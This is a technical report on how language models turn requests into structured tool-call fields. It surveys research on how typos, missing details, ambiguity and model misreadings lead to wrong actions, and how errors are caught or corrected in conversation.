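# Faulty and Misread Instructions to Language Models: Kinds of Error, Their Effects, and Correction Through Conversation

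## How a language model turns a request into an action

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. People use these models to get answers and, increasingly, to carry out tasks. Someone might type "move my dentist appointment to Friday" or "plan a route home with a stop at the pharmacy". To act on such a request, software must first turn it into a definite task, a step called instruction parsing. The output is often a set of fields, each holding one piece of information the task needs, such as a place, a time or a limit. A program can then use these fields to search a map, change a calendar entry or pay a bill.

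Fields are much older than language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace them to GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977 that stored the details of a user's task in a "frame" made up of "slots". Programmers who connect models to other software now mostly call fields "arguments" or "parameters".

### From typed text to filled-in fields

Before a language model processes a request, software splits the text into tokens, pieces that the model handles as single units. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token in English. Common words tend to stay whole, while rare ones break up. *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four: "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". OpenAI notes that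 the split also depends on spelling, capitalization and the surrounding text, so "red" and "Red" can be different tokens. One wrong letter can therefore change the tokens the model receives.

The model uses the tokens to form a reading of what the person wants done and with what details. This reading usually shows only in what the model writes next. In *PluginEval*, a test of how well models use software tools, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) split the step into three decisions: whether the request needs a tool at all, whether the available tool can do what the person asks, and whether the request contains enough information to fill in the tool's required fields. If that information is missing, the right output is no call. In *Bridging the Gap Between LLMs and Human Intentions*, Chang, Lu and colleagues (2025) also distinguish understanding an instruction from inferring the intention behind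 it. They note that misreadings accumulate over a conversation, since later replies build on earlier ones.

The model then writes the fields, normally in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field's name with a value. In an example from OpenAI's programming guide *Function calling*, an application offers the model a tool named get_weather, which takes a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model responds with a call to get_weather with Paris as the location. The application's code, not the model, runs the tool and sends back the result, say 25 degrees, which the model turns into the sentence the user sees.

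A developer describes the fields of such a call in a schema, which lists what must appear and what type of value each field takes. Older models often violated the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a GPT-4 model from 2023 scored under 40% on a test of complex schemas, while a newer model trained on schemas scored 93%. Constraining the newer model's output raised its score to 100%. After every token, the software works out which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all others to practically zero.

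The constraint covers only the form of the output, so a location field can hold Paris, Texas, when the user meant Paris, France. The constraint can also cause errors when a request doesn't fit the schema, because the model will still try to fill it. OpenAI's current guide to the feature, *Structured outputs*, warns that this can produce invented values and suggests telling the model to return empty fields in such cases.

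The system then matches the fields against a map, a database or a list of available tools. This catches some errors, since a search for a street that isn't on the map will normally return nothing. It is much less likely to catch a value that is wrong but exists. While building their test, Xu and colleagues found that removing the step that judges a call's content raised the false positive rate from 0% to 78%, because a call can have a valid form, run without an error and still return something irrelevant.

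### Parsers and agents

Builders of these systems have two basic designs to choose from, and the choice affects where an error can surface.

In the parser design, the model writes the fields, and an ordinary program does all or nearly all of the remaining work. *SPL* (2026) credits the pattern to LLM+P, an April 2023 system in which a language model wrote a planning problem in a formal language, a conventional planner solved it, and the model put the solution back into prose. According to *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions* (2026), the usual reason for the split is to bypass the model's own errors in arithmetic and logic. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) documents models that still work through the problem in their own reasoning even when a solver is available,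 which wastes tokens, most of all on hard cases.

Some parser systems add a check between the model and the solver. In *SokoBench* (2026), a study of box-pushing puzzles, a validator tests whether the model's description of the puzzle is well formed, and the system returns any errors to the model in plain language. After three failed attempts, the system tells the user that it found no solution. This kind of check catches malformed descriptions but would miss a well-formed description of the wrong puzzle.

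In the agent design, the same model parses the request and acts on it. It calls a tool, receives the result, and then either answers or calls another tool, and the application can repeat this loop for as long as the task requires. The model fills in a few fields for each call, and what it writes for the fourth call may depend on the result of the third, so the fields are never all in one place where a person could review them.

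An agent has a chance to detect an error because the tool's results return to the model, but it can still miss it. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), three frontier models with no added safeguard gave a wrong count in 59% to 89% of the runs in which a tool had silently failed. The fault in those runs was in the tool's reply rather than the parsing.

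### A city walk, field by field

*LLMAP* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a route planner built on the parser design. In one example, a user wants a city walk today that includes a museum, a park and a meal at a famous restaurant. The museum should come before the park because museums get more crowded later in the day. The user wants to "take my time" but has to be back at the hotel by 7 PM for a soccer match.

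Yuan and colleagues describe in words what the model should extract from this. In the template LLMAP asks the model to fill, the extracted information would look roughly as follows.

| Field | Basis in the request | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Places | museum, park, restaurant | museum, park, restaurant |
| Time limit | back by 7 PM | 19:00 |
| Ordering | museum before park | museum, then park |
| Quality weight | "take my time" | 0.7 |
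| Distance weight | "take my time" | 0.3 |

The two weights are illustrative. The template requires two numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the user's phrase specifies only that quality should get the larger one.

The template has no field for much of the request. "Famous" applies only to the restaurant, but the template has a single quality weight for the whole route. It also leaves out the reason for going to the museum early, so the rule would still apply if the museum were quiet all day. And because the template requires times on the hour, it could not exactly record that a user had to be back by 6:30. These losses come from the template's design and would occur even if the model understood English perfectly.

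Next, the program searches a map service for real museums, parks and restaurants, and retrieves their ratings, number of reviews, locations and opening hours. Three stops allow six possible orders, and the museum rule leaves three. For each of these the program builds a graph of the candidate places and runs a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the best actual museum, park and restaurant for that order. It throws out any route that ends after the time limit or reaches a place after closing. Among the survivors it picks the one with the highest score, which is essentially

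score = a × (ratings and review counts of the places visited) − b × (travel time),

where a and b come from the quality and distance weights. If no route with all three stops survives, the program tries routes with fewer. If nothing works it returns the direct trip from start to finish.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the task without the planner. They gave a model the request and ten candidate places of each type, including coordinates and opening hours, and asked it to output the route itself. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, produced routes that averaged 73 km, covered 55% of the requested stops and broke the opening-hours rule 59% of the time. When the same model only parsed the request for LLMAP's planner, the routes averaged 30 km, covered 90% of the requested stops and never broke the opening-hours rule. This is weak evidence about agents in general, because the models in this comparison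 were all small and had to produce the route from one long prompt, with no tools to call and no results to react to.

### How accurately models fill the fields

To measure the parsing on its own, Yuan and colleagues needed requests whose correct fields they already knew, so they worked backwards. They drew 1,000 random sets of fields: one to five stops from a list of five types (shopping malls, supermarkets, pharmacies, banks and libraries), sometimes a time limit between 17:00 and 24:00, sometimes an ordering rule, and a pair of weights. GPT-4o then wrote a natural-sounding request for each set, without stating the weights as numbers. Twelve models had to recover the fields. These are the scores of the two strongest, with a plain prompt:

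| Field | Measure | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | F1 score, which penalizes both missing and superfluous items | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Ordering | F1 score | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Time limit | share exactly right | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Preference weights | similarity to the true weights | 89.4% | 90.3% |

Prompting for step-by-step reasoning changed little for these two, though it took GPT-4o to 99.0% on time limits. It helped the weakest model, Phi-3-mini, much more, raising it from 51% to 100% on places, mainly because the model stopped producing malformed output. It made some other models worse, and they began to read ordering rules into plain lists of errands.

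The time-limit percentages for all twelve models fit a denominator of 310, about the number of requests one would expect to contain a limit. If that is the right denominator, o1 got 30 limits wrong and GPT-4o got 6 wrong. Similarity is one minus the average gap between the model's weights and the true ones, so 90% means that the weights were off by about 0.1 on average. The true weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a program that always answered 0.5 and 0.5 would score around 73%. The 90% is therefore less impressive than it looks next to the other rows, and part of the difficulty is that the phrases themselves are vague.

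These scores come from easy conditions. The requests contained no deliberate errors, and GPT-4o had instructions to mention every field in a set order, so nothing was missing. The models had to recognize only five types of place. They date from 2024 or earlier, and current models would presumably do better on the same test.

Newer models still make many mistakes on harder requests. PluginEval has 2,500 Chinese-language requests that call for one or more of 63 tools, and Xu and colleagues deliberately made many of them difficult. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-235B each chose the right tools but filled in at least one field wrongly in 17% to 21% of these requests. Dates and times were the most common source of error for every model, at 8% to 10% of requests. With a larger share of easy requests, the rate of wrong fields fell to between 8% and 12%. Another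 language model graded the answers, and human reviewers who checked a sample upheld 88% to 93% of its verdicts of a wrong field, so the true rates may be a little lower. Taking the two tests together, I think accuracy depends heavily on how many tools and kinds of value are involved, and models have trouble with time in both.

### What one wrong field does

If the model in the city walk example writes 21:00 instead of 19:00 for the time limit, with every other field correct, the map search returns the same results because it uses only the types of place. The planner compares the same three orders but tests each route against 21:00, so a route that includes a better-rated restaurant across town and ends at 20:15 now passes. That route may well win, because quality has the larger weight. If it does, the planner correctly finds no violation of the fields it was given, but the user misses the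 start of the match.

No step in this chain compares the fields with the original sentence. Every check after the parse tests against the fields, so a planner with guarantees can still return a wrong result with no sign of error.

Yuan and colleagues' results contain a measured version of the same thing. When they gave the planner the true fields, its routes overran the users' time limits by 0.00 hours. With o1 as the parser the figure was 0.34 hours, or about twenty minutes, and only the parser had changed. The problem extends to how researchers score such systems. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), a study of models that write problems for solvers, *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026)

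 raises the point that a high success rate may partly reflect a verifier that tolerates solutions with the wrong meaning.

Malformed output can go unnoticed in a similar way. When a model's JSON is unusable, LLMAP substitutes default fields: no places, no time limit, and weights of 0.5 each. The planner then returns a direct trip from start to finish. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a bank, a library, a supermarket and a shopping mall, and the route planned with Phi-3-mini as the parser includes none of them. The fallback keeps the system from crashing, but it also hides the failure unless the user checks the stops.

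A missing stop is easy to see on a map, but a return time that is an hour or so too late is much easier to overlook, and only the user knows about the soccer match. LLMAP lets the user correct the fields in conversation, which Yuan and colleagues illustrate with six example errors, but the user has to spot the problem first.

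## Ways of classifying faulty and misread instructions

A planner can receive a time limit of 21:00 instead of 19:00 because the user made a typing error, because the user wrote a vague phrase like "this evening", or because the model misread a clear sentence. The planner handles all three identically, but they need different remedies. A program that checks the rest of the request might catch the typing error. Only the user can say which hour "this evening" meant. When the model has misread a clear sentence, the user is usually the first to notice.

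Three groups of researchers have sorted faulty or misread requests into types. Their lists differ considerably, largely because each group obtained its examples differently.

### Where the examples came from

Yuan and colleagues illustrate six errors in a figure of a user talking to their route planner. They classify three as linguistic errors in the user's wording and attribute the other three to the model's reasoning. In one reasoning error, the user mentions a deadline without an exact time, and the model can't fill in the time limit. In another, the user asks the system to "quickly" find something, and the model takes this to mean that the route should be fast. In the third, the user gives finding a place for lunch as one reason to visit a shopping mall, and the model adds the lunch place as a separate stop. Yuan and colleagues conclude that conversation corrects such errors effectively,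 but six chosen exchanges show only that a correction can work. They did not count how often each error occurs or how often a correction succeeds.

The grouping is also open to dispute. The missing deadline is a gap in the request, because no model can infer an hour that the user never gave. The "quickly" example is harder to place. Yuan and colleagues call the instruction ambiguous, but if most readers would attach "quickly" to "find", the request was clear enough and the model misread it. Which description is right depends on how a careful person would read the sentence, and a demonstration doesn't show that.

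For *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) picked 100 APIs (interfaces through which one program can call another) from an existing collection covering subjects from sports to finance. Ten volunteers, all with a bachelor's degree, good English and some experience of language models, each wrote one request per API, 1,000 in total. Wang and colleagues then went through the requests by hand and sorted the problematic ones into four categories.

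Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mis-prompt*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with categories and then having GPT-4o write questions to fit them. The categories came from earlier research on writing mistakes, factual errors in summaries, logical fallacies and unclear claims (studied in misinformation research). For factual errors, GPT-4o turned false claims from a fact-checking dataset into questions that take the claim for granted. For logical errors, it started from wrong answers to a commonsense quiz. For incomplete information, it took very short stories and added a question that the story doesn't answer. It also wrote questions from scratch, following a rule for each subclass, such as deliberately misspelling some words for spelling errors.

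The resulting set has 14,696 faulty questions in 4 classes and 14 subclasses. (The paper's table prints the total as 14,969, but its class counts add up to the smaller number.) Three master's students checked 1,470 of the questions and judged that about 94% needed no change. This check supports the labels, but it doesn't show that the errors are typical. Few people make errors like those in one of the spelling examples, "Whear can I find the histori of the renowns Renaissance art?"

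### How often people make each kind of error

Only the volunteers' requests give any idea of how common each kind of error is, because GPT-4o wrote roughly 1,000 questions for every Mis-prompt subclass by design. Wang and colleagues found the following shares among the problematic requests.

| Category | Example | Share | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key information | "Set an alarm to wake me up", with no time | 56.0% | Ask for the information |
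| Errors in the information | A login request with mistyped account details | 17.3% | Ask for the correct information |
| Beyond the tools | A request that none of the available APIs can fulfil | 15.3% | Decline, and make no call |
| Several possible referents | The director of "The Matrix", when several versions exist | 11.3% | Name the candidates and ask |

The percentages match 84, 26, 23 and 17 cases out of 150. If 150 is the right total, about 15% of the volunteers' requests had a problem. The counts in the bottom three rows are small enough that a few more or fewer cases could change their order.

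The way the volunteers worked could have pushed the largest figure up or down. They could see what information the API needed, so ordinary users, who can't, might leave out more. But the volunteers didn't need to wake up at any particular time, and someone who really wants an alarm has an hour in mind and is more likely to type it. The share of requests the tools couldn't handle is probably lower than in everyday use, because each volunteer wrote for an existing API, while real users often don't know what a system can do.

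Wang and colleagues' scheme has no category for spelling or grammar. The nearest is errors in the information, which covers wrong values such as a bad password. A plausible reason is that they were looking for requests that would make a tool call fail, and "wether in Paris" still produces the right call. About a fifth of the questions in Mis-prompt concern spelling, grammar and punctuation. Neither scheme covers clear requests that the model gets wrong, because both classify the requests themselves. Of these schemes, only the six route-planning examples include such a case.

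Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, NoisyToolBench, by taking 200 problem-free requests from the same collection as the APIs and altering them by hand to introduce the four kinds of problem, rather than using the volunteers' faulty requests directly. Annotators added the question a model should ask, the answer a user would give, and the correct tool call, and a second person verified each entry. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model reacts to a planted problem as the annotators expected. Wang and colleagues used it to test Ask-when-Needed, a prompting method that tells the model to check a request before calling a tool.

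### Which errors the models pointed out

Zeng and colleagues gave Mis-prompt questions to thirteen models from 2024 without warning them that anything might be wrong. The test set was a tenth of the faulty questions plus an equal proportion of correct ones from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply said that the question contained an error, identified the error, corrected it, and advised the user on how to improve the question. Identification and correction each have two F1 scores, one for attempting the task and one for doing it correctly, and the other two tasks have one each. A model's overall score is the average of these six, which range from 0 to 100.

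Claude 3.5 did best with an average of 50.8. GPT-4o scored 37.0, and the mean for all thirteen models was 37.5. GPT-4o's results by class were as follows.

| Class | What it covers | Questions in the dataset | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Spelling, grammar, punctuation | 3,135 | 11.5 |
| Incomplete information | An unnamed person, place, time or subject | 4,164 | 32.5 |
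| Logical errors | Irrelevant premises, unwarranted assumptions, weak evidence, wordplay | 4,288 | 38.7 |
| Factual errors | A wrong relation, entity or circumstance | 3,109 | 55.2 |

Some instructions contain factual errors, such as a question about how Thomas Edison won the Nobel Prize for Literature. GPT-4o probably does best on these because it has learned the facts, and the question is hard to answer without addressing the false claim.

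The averages are not really comparable across classes, because each combines scores for advice and accurate correction. When a question leaves out a place name, the model has nothing to correct it with, and the sensible reply is to ask for the name. GPT-4o scored 48.4 for advice on incomplete questions and only 7.8 for accurate correction. Some questions classed as incomplete are complete requests. In one, a girl named Melody visits an aquarium, and the user asks which city it is in. The story doesn't name the city, and telling the user so would fully answer the question, but the reference reply treats the question itself as the mistake.

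The automatic grading adds some uncertainty too. GPT-4o wrote the reference replies and many of the questions, and it graded every model, including itself. When students regraded a tenth of the test set, their scores differed from the automatic ones by 5.6% on average. But the gap was larger for GPT-4o's own rate of saying that a question contained an error, which was 21.7 according to the students and 43.5 according to the automatic judge.

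Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned six open models, continuing their training on the benchmark's other questions and reference replies. The models' average scores rose from between 22 and 43 to between 82 and 90. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, rose from 43.2 to 89.6, and Yi-1.5-6B from 22.2 to 86.0. Accurate correction remained the weakest skill, at 63 to 71.

Much of this gain could come from learning the benchmark's conventions. The training replies follow a fixed pattern that starts by stating that the question contains an error, and the judge checks for such a statement. The test and training questions also come from the same generator. The correct questions come from a separate source, so a tuned model might learn to recognize faulty ones by their style. The improvement may still be real, but the experiment doesn't show that the tuned models would handle actual users' mistakes any better.

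### Should a silently fixed typo count as a failure?

The grading rule explains much of GPT-4o's low score of 11.5 on language errors. To get credit for detection, a reply must state explicitly that the question contains an error. The reference reply to the Renaissance question lists "whear", "histori" and "renowns" as misspelled, gives the right spellings and restates the question. A reply that recommended three good books on Renaissance art without mentioning the misspellings would fail on detection.

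The published scores allow a closer look. Within a subclass every question is faulty, so a false alarm is impossible and the F1 score reduces to

F1 = 2k / (k + n),

where n is the number of questions and k is the number of replies that pass. All six of GPT-4o's spelling scores fit n = 93. If that is right, the counts are these:

| What the reply did | F1 score | Replies out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
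| Said that the question contained an error | 2.1 | 1 |
| Tried to identify the error | 4.2 | 2 |
| Identified it correctly | 0.0 | 0 |
| Tried to correct it | 26.2 | 14 |
| Corrected it accurately | 19.4 | 10 |
| Advised the user on wording | 10.2 | 5 |

GPT-4o corrected the spelling far more often than it pointed out an error, so some replies evidently fixed the wording without comment. For the rest, the benchmark doesn't score whether the reply answered the question the user meant, so a helpful answer and a confused one both get zero.

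The rule is unfair for a question like the Renaissance one. The user could plausibly have meant only one thing, the model can answer the question, and pointing out spelling mistakes wastes the user's time. A model that followed the reference replies faithfully would begin every answer to a hurried message with a list of typos.

The models may also have seen errors that they didn't mention. When Zeng and colleagues told GPT-4o to check the question for mistakes first and report any to the user, its average score over all classes rose from 37.0 to 77.7. A single worked example raised it to 75.2, even though the example covered only one kind of error, a missing place name. So the 37.0 mostly reflects what GPT-4o mentions when nobody asks. Zeng and colleagues don't break the improved scores down by class, and the score for spelling errors may have risen less than the others.

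The rule makes sense for some typos. If someone asks for the opening hours of "Marten's Pharmacy", and the town has a Martin's and a Marden's, a model that picks one without telling the user makes a silent assumption. The user would want to know, and a short mention of the chosen name would be enough. Some Mis-prompt questions may be of this type, because the instructions to GPT-4o asked for punctuation errors that affect the meaning. But the published punctuation example, a stray semicolon in a question about Beethoven, does not change the meaning.

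A fairer benchmark would first check whether the reply answers the intended question. It would require the reply to mention the error only where the model had to choose between plausible corrections or where a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Mis-prompt's rule can stay as it is for false claims, because a user who thinks that Edison won a literature prize will go on believing it unless the reply corrects the mistake.

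### The types side by side

The table below combines the published categories and splits some of them into narrower ones. Its entries are judgments based on the definitions and examples, not measurements.

| Type | Who made the error | Does the text alone reveal the intended meaning? | Can the model notice? | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo that produces a non-word ("whear") | User | Usually | Yes, from the spelling | A silent correction, or a mention if a name is involved |
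| Real-word error: a typo that produces another valid word or name | User | Only if the rest of the request points to it | Only if something else in the request conflicts with it | Showing the value to the user before acting |
| Grammar or punctuation mistake | User | Usually | Yes, unless the result is another valid sentence | A silent correction, or a question if the meaning changes |
| Nonexistent entity: a place, product or record that doesn't exist, or not in this system | User, or the system's data | Rarely, though a similar name may suggest it | Yes, with a search of good data | Saying so and offering close matches |
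| False premise: a mistaken claim that the request takes for granted | User | It reveals what the user believes, less often what they need | If the model knows the fact or looks it up | Stating the correct fact |
| Underspecified request: needed information is missing | User | No | Yes, if the task has a required field for it | A question, or a default that the user can see |
| Vague request: a term has no sharp boundary, such as "soon" | User | Roughly | Yes, but a model can easily write a number and move on | A question, or a stated guess |
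| Ambiguous request: two or more distinct readings with different results | User | No | Only if the model considers the other reading | A question that names the readings |
| Request beyond the tools | Nobody, since the request may be perfectly sensible | Yes | Yes, by comparing it with the list of tools | Saying that the system can't do it |
| Misinterpretation: a wrong reading of a clear request | Model | Yes | Rarely, because the wrong reading looks right to it | A correction from the user, or a comparison with the original words |

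Users made most of these errors, but who made an error is a poor guide to who can discover it. If a user asks for an alarm without giving a time, a program can detect the omission by finding a required field empty. Often only the user can see that the model has misinterpreted an instruction.

A model can notice an error only if the error conflicts with something, such as a dictionary, a schema, a map or another part of the request. Vague and ambiguous requests don't create such a conflict, and neither do real-word errors that happen to fit. Software checks have the same limit. *Map2Route* (2026), a benchmark for planning routes from written instructions, uses checks that find broken programs and contradictions with the map, and sends the errors back to the model for repair, but these checks don't establish that the program means the same as the instruction.

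A conflict can also mislead when the system's data is incomplete. *CRAFT* (2026), another route-planning study, found real places in their correct locations that were missing from its map data. A program that relies on such a map cannot tell these places from invented ones, so the row for nonexistent entities lists the system's data as a possible source of the error.

### One misspelled street

Suppose a woman who lives on Barton Street types "take me home to Burton Street, with a stop at a pharmacy". One letter is wrong, and the type of error depends on the town.

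If the town has a Burton Street as well, she has made a real-word error. The model copies the name correctly into the destination field, the map finds the street, and the planner picks a good pharmacy on the way there, so every check passes. The only clue is the word "home", and it helps only if the system has her address on file. In that case, the model can notice that the street she typed doesn't match her home address and ask which one she meant.

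If the town has no Burton Street, the same typo refers to a nonexistent entity. The search returns nothing, and the system can offer Barton Street as a close match. If the town also has a Burton Road, the request is ambiguous. The model can't tell whether the user got the letter or the word "Street" wrong, so it has good reason to ask before setting off.

The map might also be out of date. Say she has just moved, Burton Street is new, and she typed it correctly. A model that finds no Burton Street and silently sends her to Barton Street has misread a clear request. The same substitution was helpful in the previous case, and the model has the same evidence in both, a name that isn't on the map and a similar one that is.

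Finally, she might type "Barton Street" correctly and the model might write "Burton Street" in the field. The planner would receive the same fields as in the real-word case and return the same wrong route. A simple program that checks whether each name in the fields also appears in the request would catch this error. It would miss the real-word error, because the name in the field would match what she typed. It would also flag every useful correction of a misspelled name, so a system would have to ask the user about a flagged name rather than assume it was wrong.

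Yuan and colleagues would call the woman's typo a linguistic error, and Wang and colleagues would probably call it an error in the information. Mis-prompt has subclasses for misspelled words and for wrong entities, and the typo fits either. Applying any of these labels requires knowing that she meant Barton Street. Researchers who plant an error know the correct text, but a model in use has only the request, its tools and whatever it has stored about the user, so it has to decide whether there is an error before it can decide which kind.

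If a user sees the wrong street on the screen, she can correct the destination by replying "no, Barton Street", whether the mistake was hers or the model's. If she doesn't look at the screen, she won't notice the mistake until she arrives.

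## Typos, misspellings and grammar mistakes

Most typos do little harm, though one in a street name can send someone to the wrong address. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, had GPT-4 check 500 real messages to a chatbot, and over 40% contained typos, grammar mistakes or unrelated material. Only some of these errors spoil the answer, and the experiments below give a fair idea of which.

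### From a wrong letter to a wrong answer

A person who reads "a youneg swan" recognizes a typo for "young". A language model receives tokens instead of letters, and the extra "e" replaces the single token for "young" with two others, "you" and "neg", which have little to do with youth. The example comes from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025).

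The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it, and passes these lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the representation of one token draw on the others, some much more than others. This can let the model put "you" and "neg" back together, partly by using "swan" as context.

Tsuji and colleagues looked for the parts of the model that handle typos. They gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important words. They also made a correctly spelled control version, splitting "young" into "y" and "oung" so that it had as many tokens as the version with the typo. Some neurons (the model's individual computing units) were more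 active for typos than for either the normal or the split version.

Switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, from 86% to 73% on definitions with one typo. Switching off a random 0.5% left it at 87%. Without the typo-responsive neurons, accuracy on clean text also fell, from 100% to 84%, so they probably handle word forms in general. Those in the early and late layers seem to work on neighbouring tokens, and those in the middle layers on the wider context.

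Models repair many typos internally, but the repair sometimes fails. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that this happens through "attention diversion". A typo breaks a familiar word into rare fragments, which take a disproportionate share of the model's attention and leave less for the words and numbers that determine the answer. In one of their examples, typos lengthened a maths problem from 48 to 63 tokens, the fragments drew 67% of the attention, and the model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4, a number it had copied from the problem.

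### What typos cost in accuracy

Zhu and colleagues altered the text in three ways. Keyboard noise replaces a letter with one next to it on the keyboard ("reaspn" for "reason"). A letter swap exchanges two adjacent letters ("porblem"). Filler adds "um" or "you know" without changing the existing words. In the main experiment they altered 10% of the words, with one error in each.

One study tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a common measure of its size) on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, three times. The largest losses came on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems.

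| Model | Clean text | Keyboard noise | Letter swaps | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 70.6% | 56.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 72.9% | 58.6% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 51.8% | 42.0% | 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 27.6% | 20.1% | 37.8% |

Filler also lengthens the prompt, but it made almost no difference. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, typos lowered scores by only 5 to 12 points, presumably because a passage often contains the same information more than once. On PIQA, where the model chooses between two ways to do an everyday physical task, typos lowered scores by 13 to 20 points. When Zhu and colleagues altered 30% of the words, every model scored between 45% and 54% on PIQA, about what guessing would give.

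They also tested GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, on 100 questions from each benchmark. With reasoning off, accuracy fell by 9.3 points under keyboard noise and 5.0 under letter swaps. With reasoning on, so that the model worked through each problem at length before answering, accuracy fell by 14.7 and 8.7 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the losses larger, perhaps because an early misreading affects more steps.

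This conclusion rests on few questions. Under keyboard noise, GPT-5.4 lost 37 correct answers out of 400 without reasoning and 59 with it, a difference of 22. HellaSwag, which tests the choice of the most plausible continuation of a text, accounts for 17 of the 22. On PIQA, reasoning halved the loss, from 16 questions to 8. On GSM8K, the benchmark where reasoning should matter most, it raised the loss from 4 questions to 9 under keyboard noise and from 15 to 23 under letter swaps. Reasoning did not remove the problem in these tests, but whether it makes the problem worse in general remains open.

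*Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller losses in reasoning models. It tested them on algebra questions in which GPT-4o had scrambled or replaced letters. The accuracy of o3-mini fell from 85.4% to 84.7%, and that of o1-mini from 83.5% to 80.7%. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, was barely affected. A likely reason for the smaller losses is that GPT-4o was told to keep the questions answerable when it added the typos.

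### Broken words and changed numbers

Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as preserving the meaning, which is true of "meltde" for "melted" but would not be true of a letter swap that turned 48 into 84. That swap, a real-word error in this report's terms, would create a different maths problem with a different correct answer, and a model that solved the new problem correctly would get no credit.

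They took GSM8K problems that a model had solved with clean text and checked which ones it got wrong after letter swaps. The model got 77% wrong when a swap had hit a number, compared with 33% when the swaps had missed the numbers. Once they accounted for whether a number was hit, neither the share of corrupted tokens nor the amount of diverted attention helped to predict failure.

A further experiment used maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added, and put the typos either in the part that mattered or in an equally long stretch of the irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the typos were in the part that mattered and by 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error, when they were in the irrelevant sentence. The fragments drew attention away in both cases.

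So the loss depends mainly on whether the typo destroys something that the model can't recover from the rest of the text. This also explains why accuracy drops more on GSM8K than on BoolQ, even though typos divert less of the model's attention there. Still, a third of the problems went wrong when the numbers were untouched, so misspelled words also cause some errors.

The share of the damage caused by fragments is harder to establish. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the damage comes from fragments or simply from longer prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B on 500 maths problems and again altering 10% of the words. As a control, they padded one version with neutral words until it was as long as the versions with typos.

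| Version | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 69.4% |
| Filler | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard noise | 62 | 64.2% |
| Letter swaps | 62 | 68.2% |

The model solved fewer problems with keyboard noise than with padding, as the theory predicts, but only ten fewer out of 500. It solved more with letter swaps than with padding, even though the swaps broke up the words as much as keyboard noise did. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They don't explain why the letter-swap result differs from the main experiment, where the same model fell to 42.0% on the same benchmark with the same share of words swapped. One possibility is that the swaps in the control mostly missed the numbers.

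Because of the exception, they rely on a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. Fragmentation was the best single predictor of whether typos would lead to a wrong answer, and its effect grew when they controlled for prompt length. But the cases combine typo rates from 5% to 30%, and higher rates both break up more words and alter more numbers. The analysis therefore can't fully separate the effect of fragmentation from the effect of altered numbers.

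### Restoring attention and tokens separately

If typos do harm by drawing attention away from the evidence, then putting the attention back should help. Zhu and colleagues tried this. They ran a model on the clean version of a problem, recorded how it distributed its attention, and imposed that pattern while the model processed the version with letter swaps. In a second condition they restored the clean embeddings, so that the model received the right token content but kept its disturbed attention. In a third they restored both. They measured the result as

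recovery = (accuracy after restoring − accuracy with typos) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos),

so 100% would mean a complete repair, and a negative figure means that the intervention made things worse.

| What they restored | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

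Restoring attention alone made results worse in every model, though for Mistral the effect could be chance. This is easy to explain when the typo is in a number. If the typo changes 48 to 84, the clean attention pattern directs the model to the right position, where it finds the wrong value. Restoring the content alone clearly helped only Llama. Restoring both recovered about half to 70% of the loss in three models, and in all four it did better than the separate effects would predict. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage content and attention together, and that fixing only one isn't enough.

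Each cell is based on 100 maths problems. Typos had lowered Qwen's score by only 14 problems, so its percentages are very unstable, and −164% means 23 more wrong answers. The test also can't separate the effect of a misread word from that of a changed number, because restoring the tokens restores the original question too.

When Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's attention to unusual tokens in an earlier study, accuracy fell further, by up to 31 points on maths. This fits Tsuji and colleagues' finding that the model needs the fragments "you" and "neg" to identify the word as "young".

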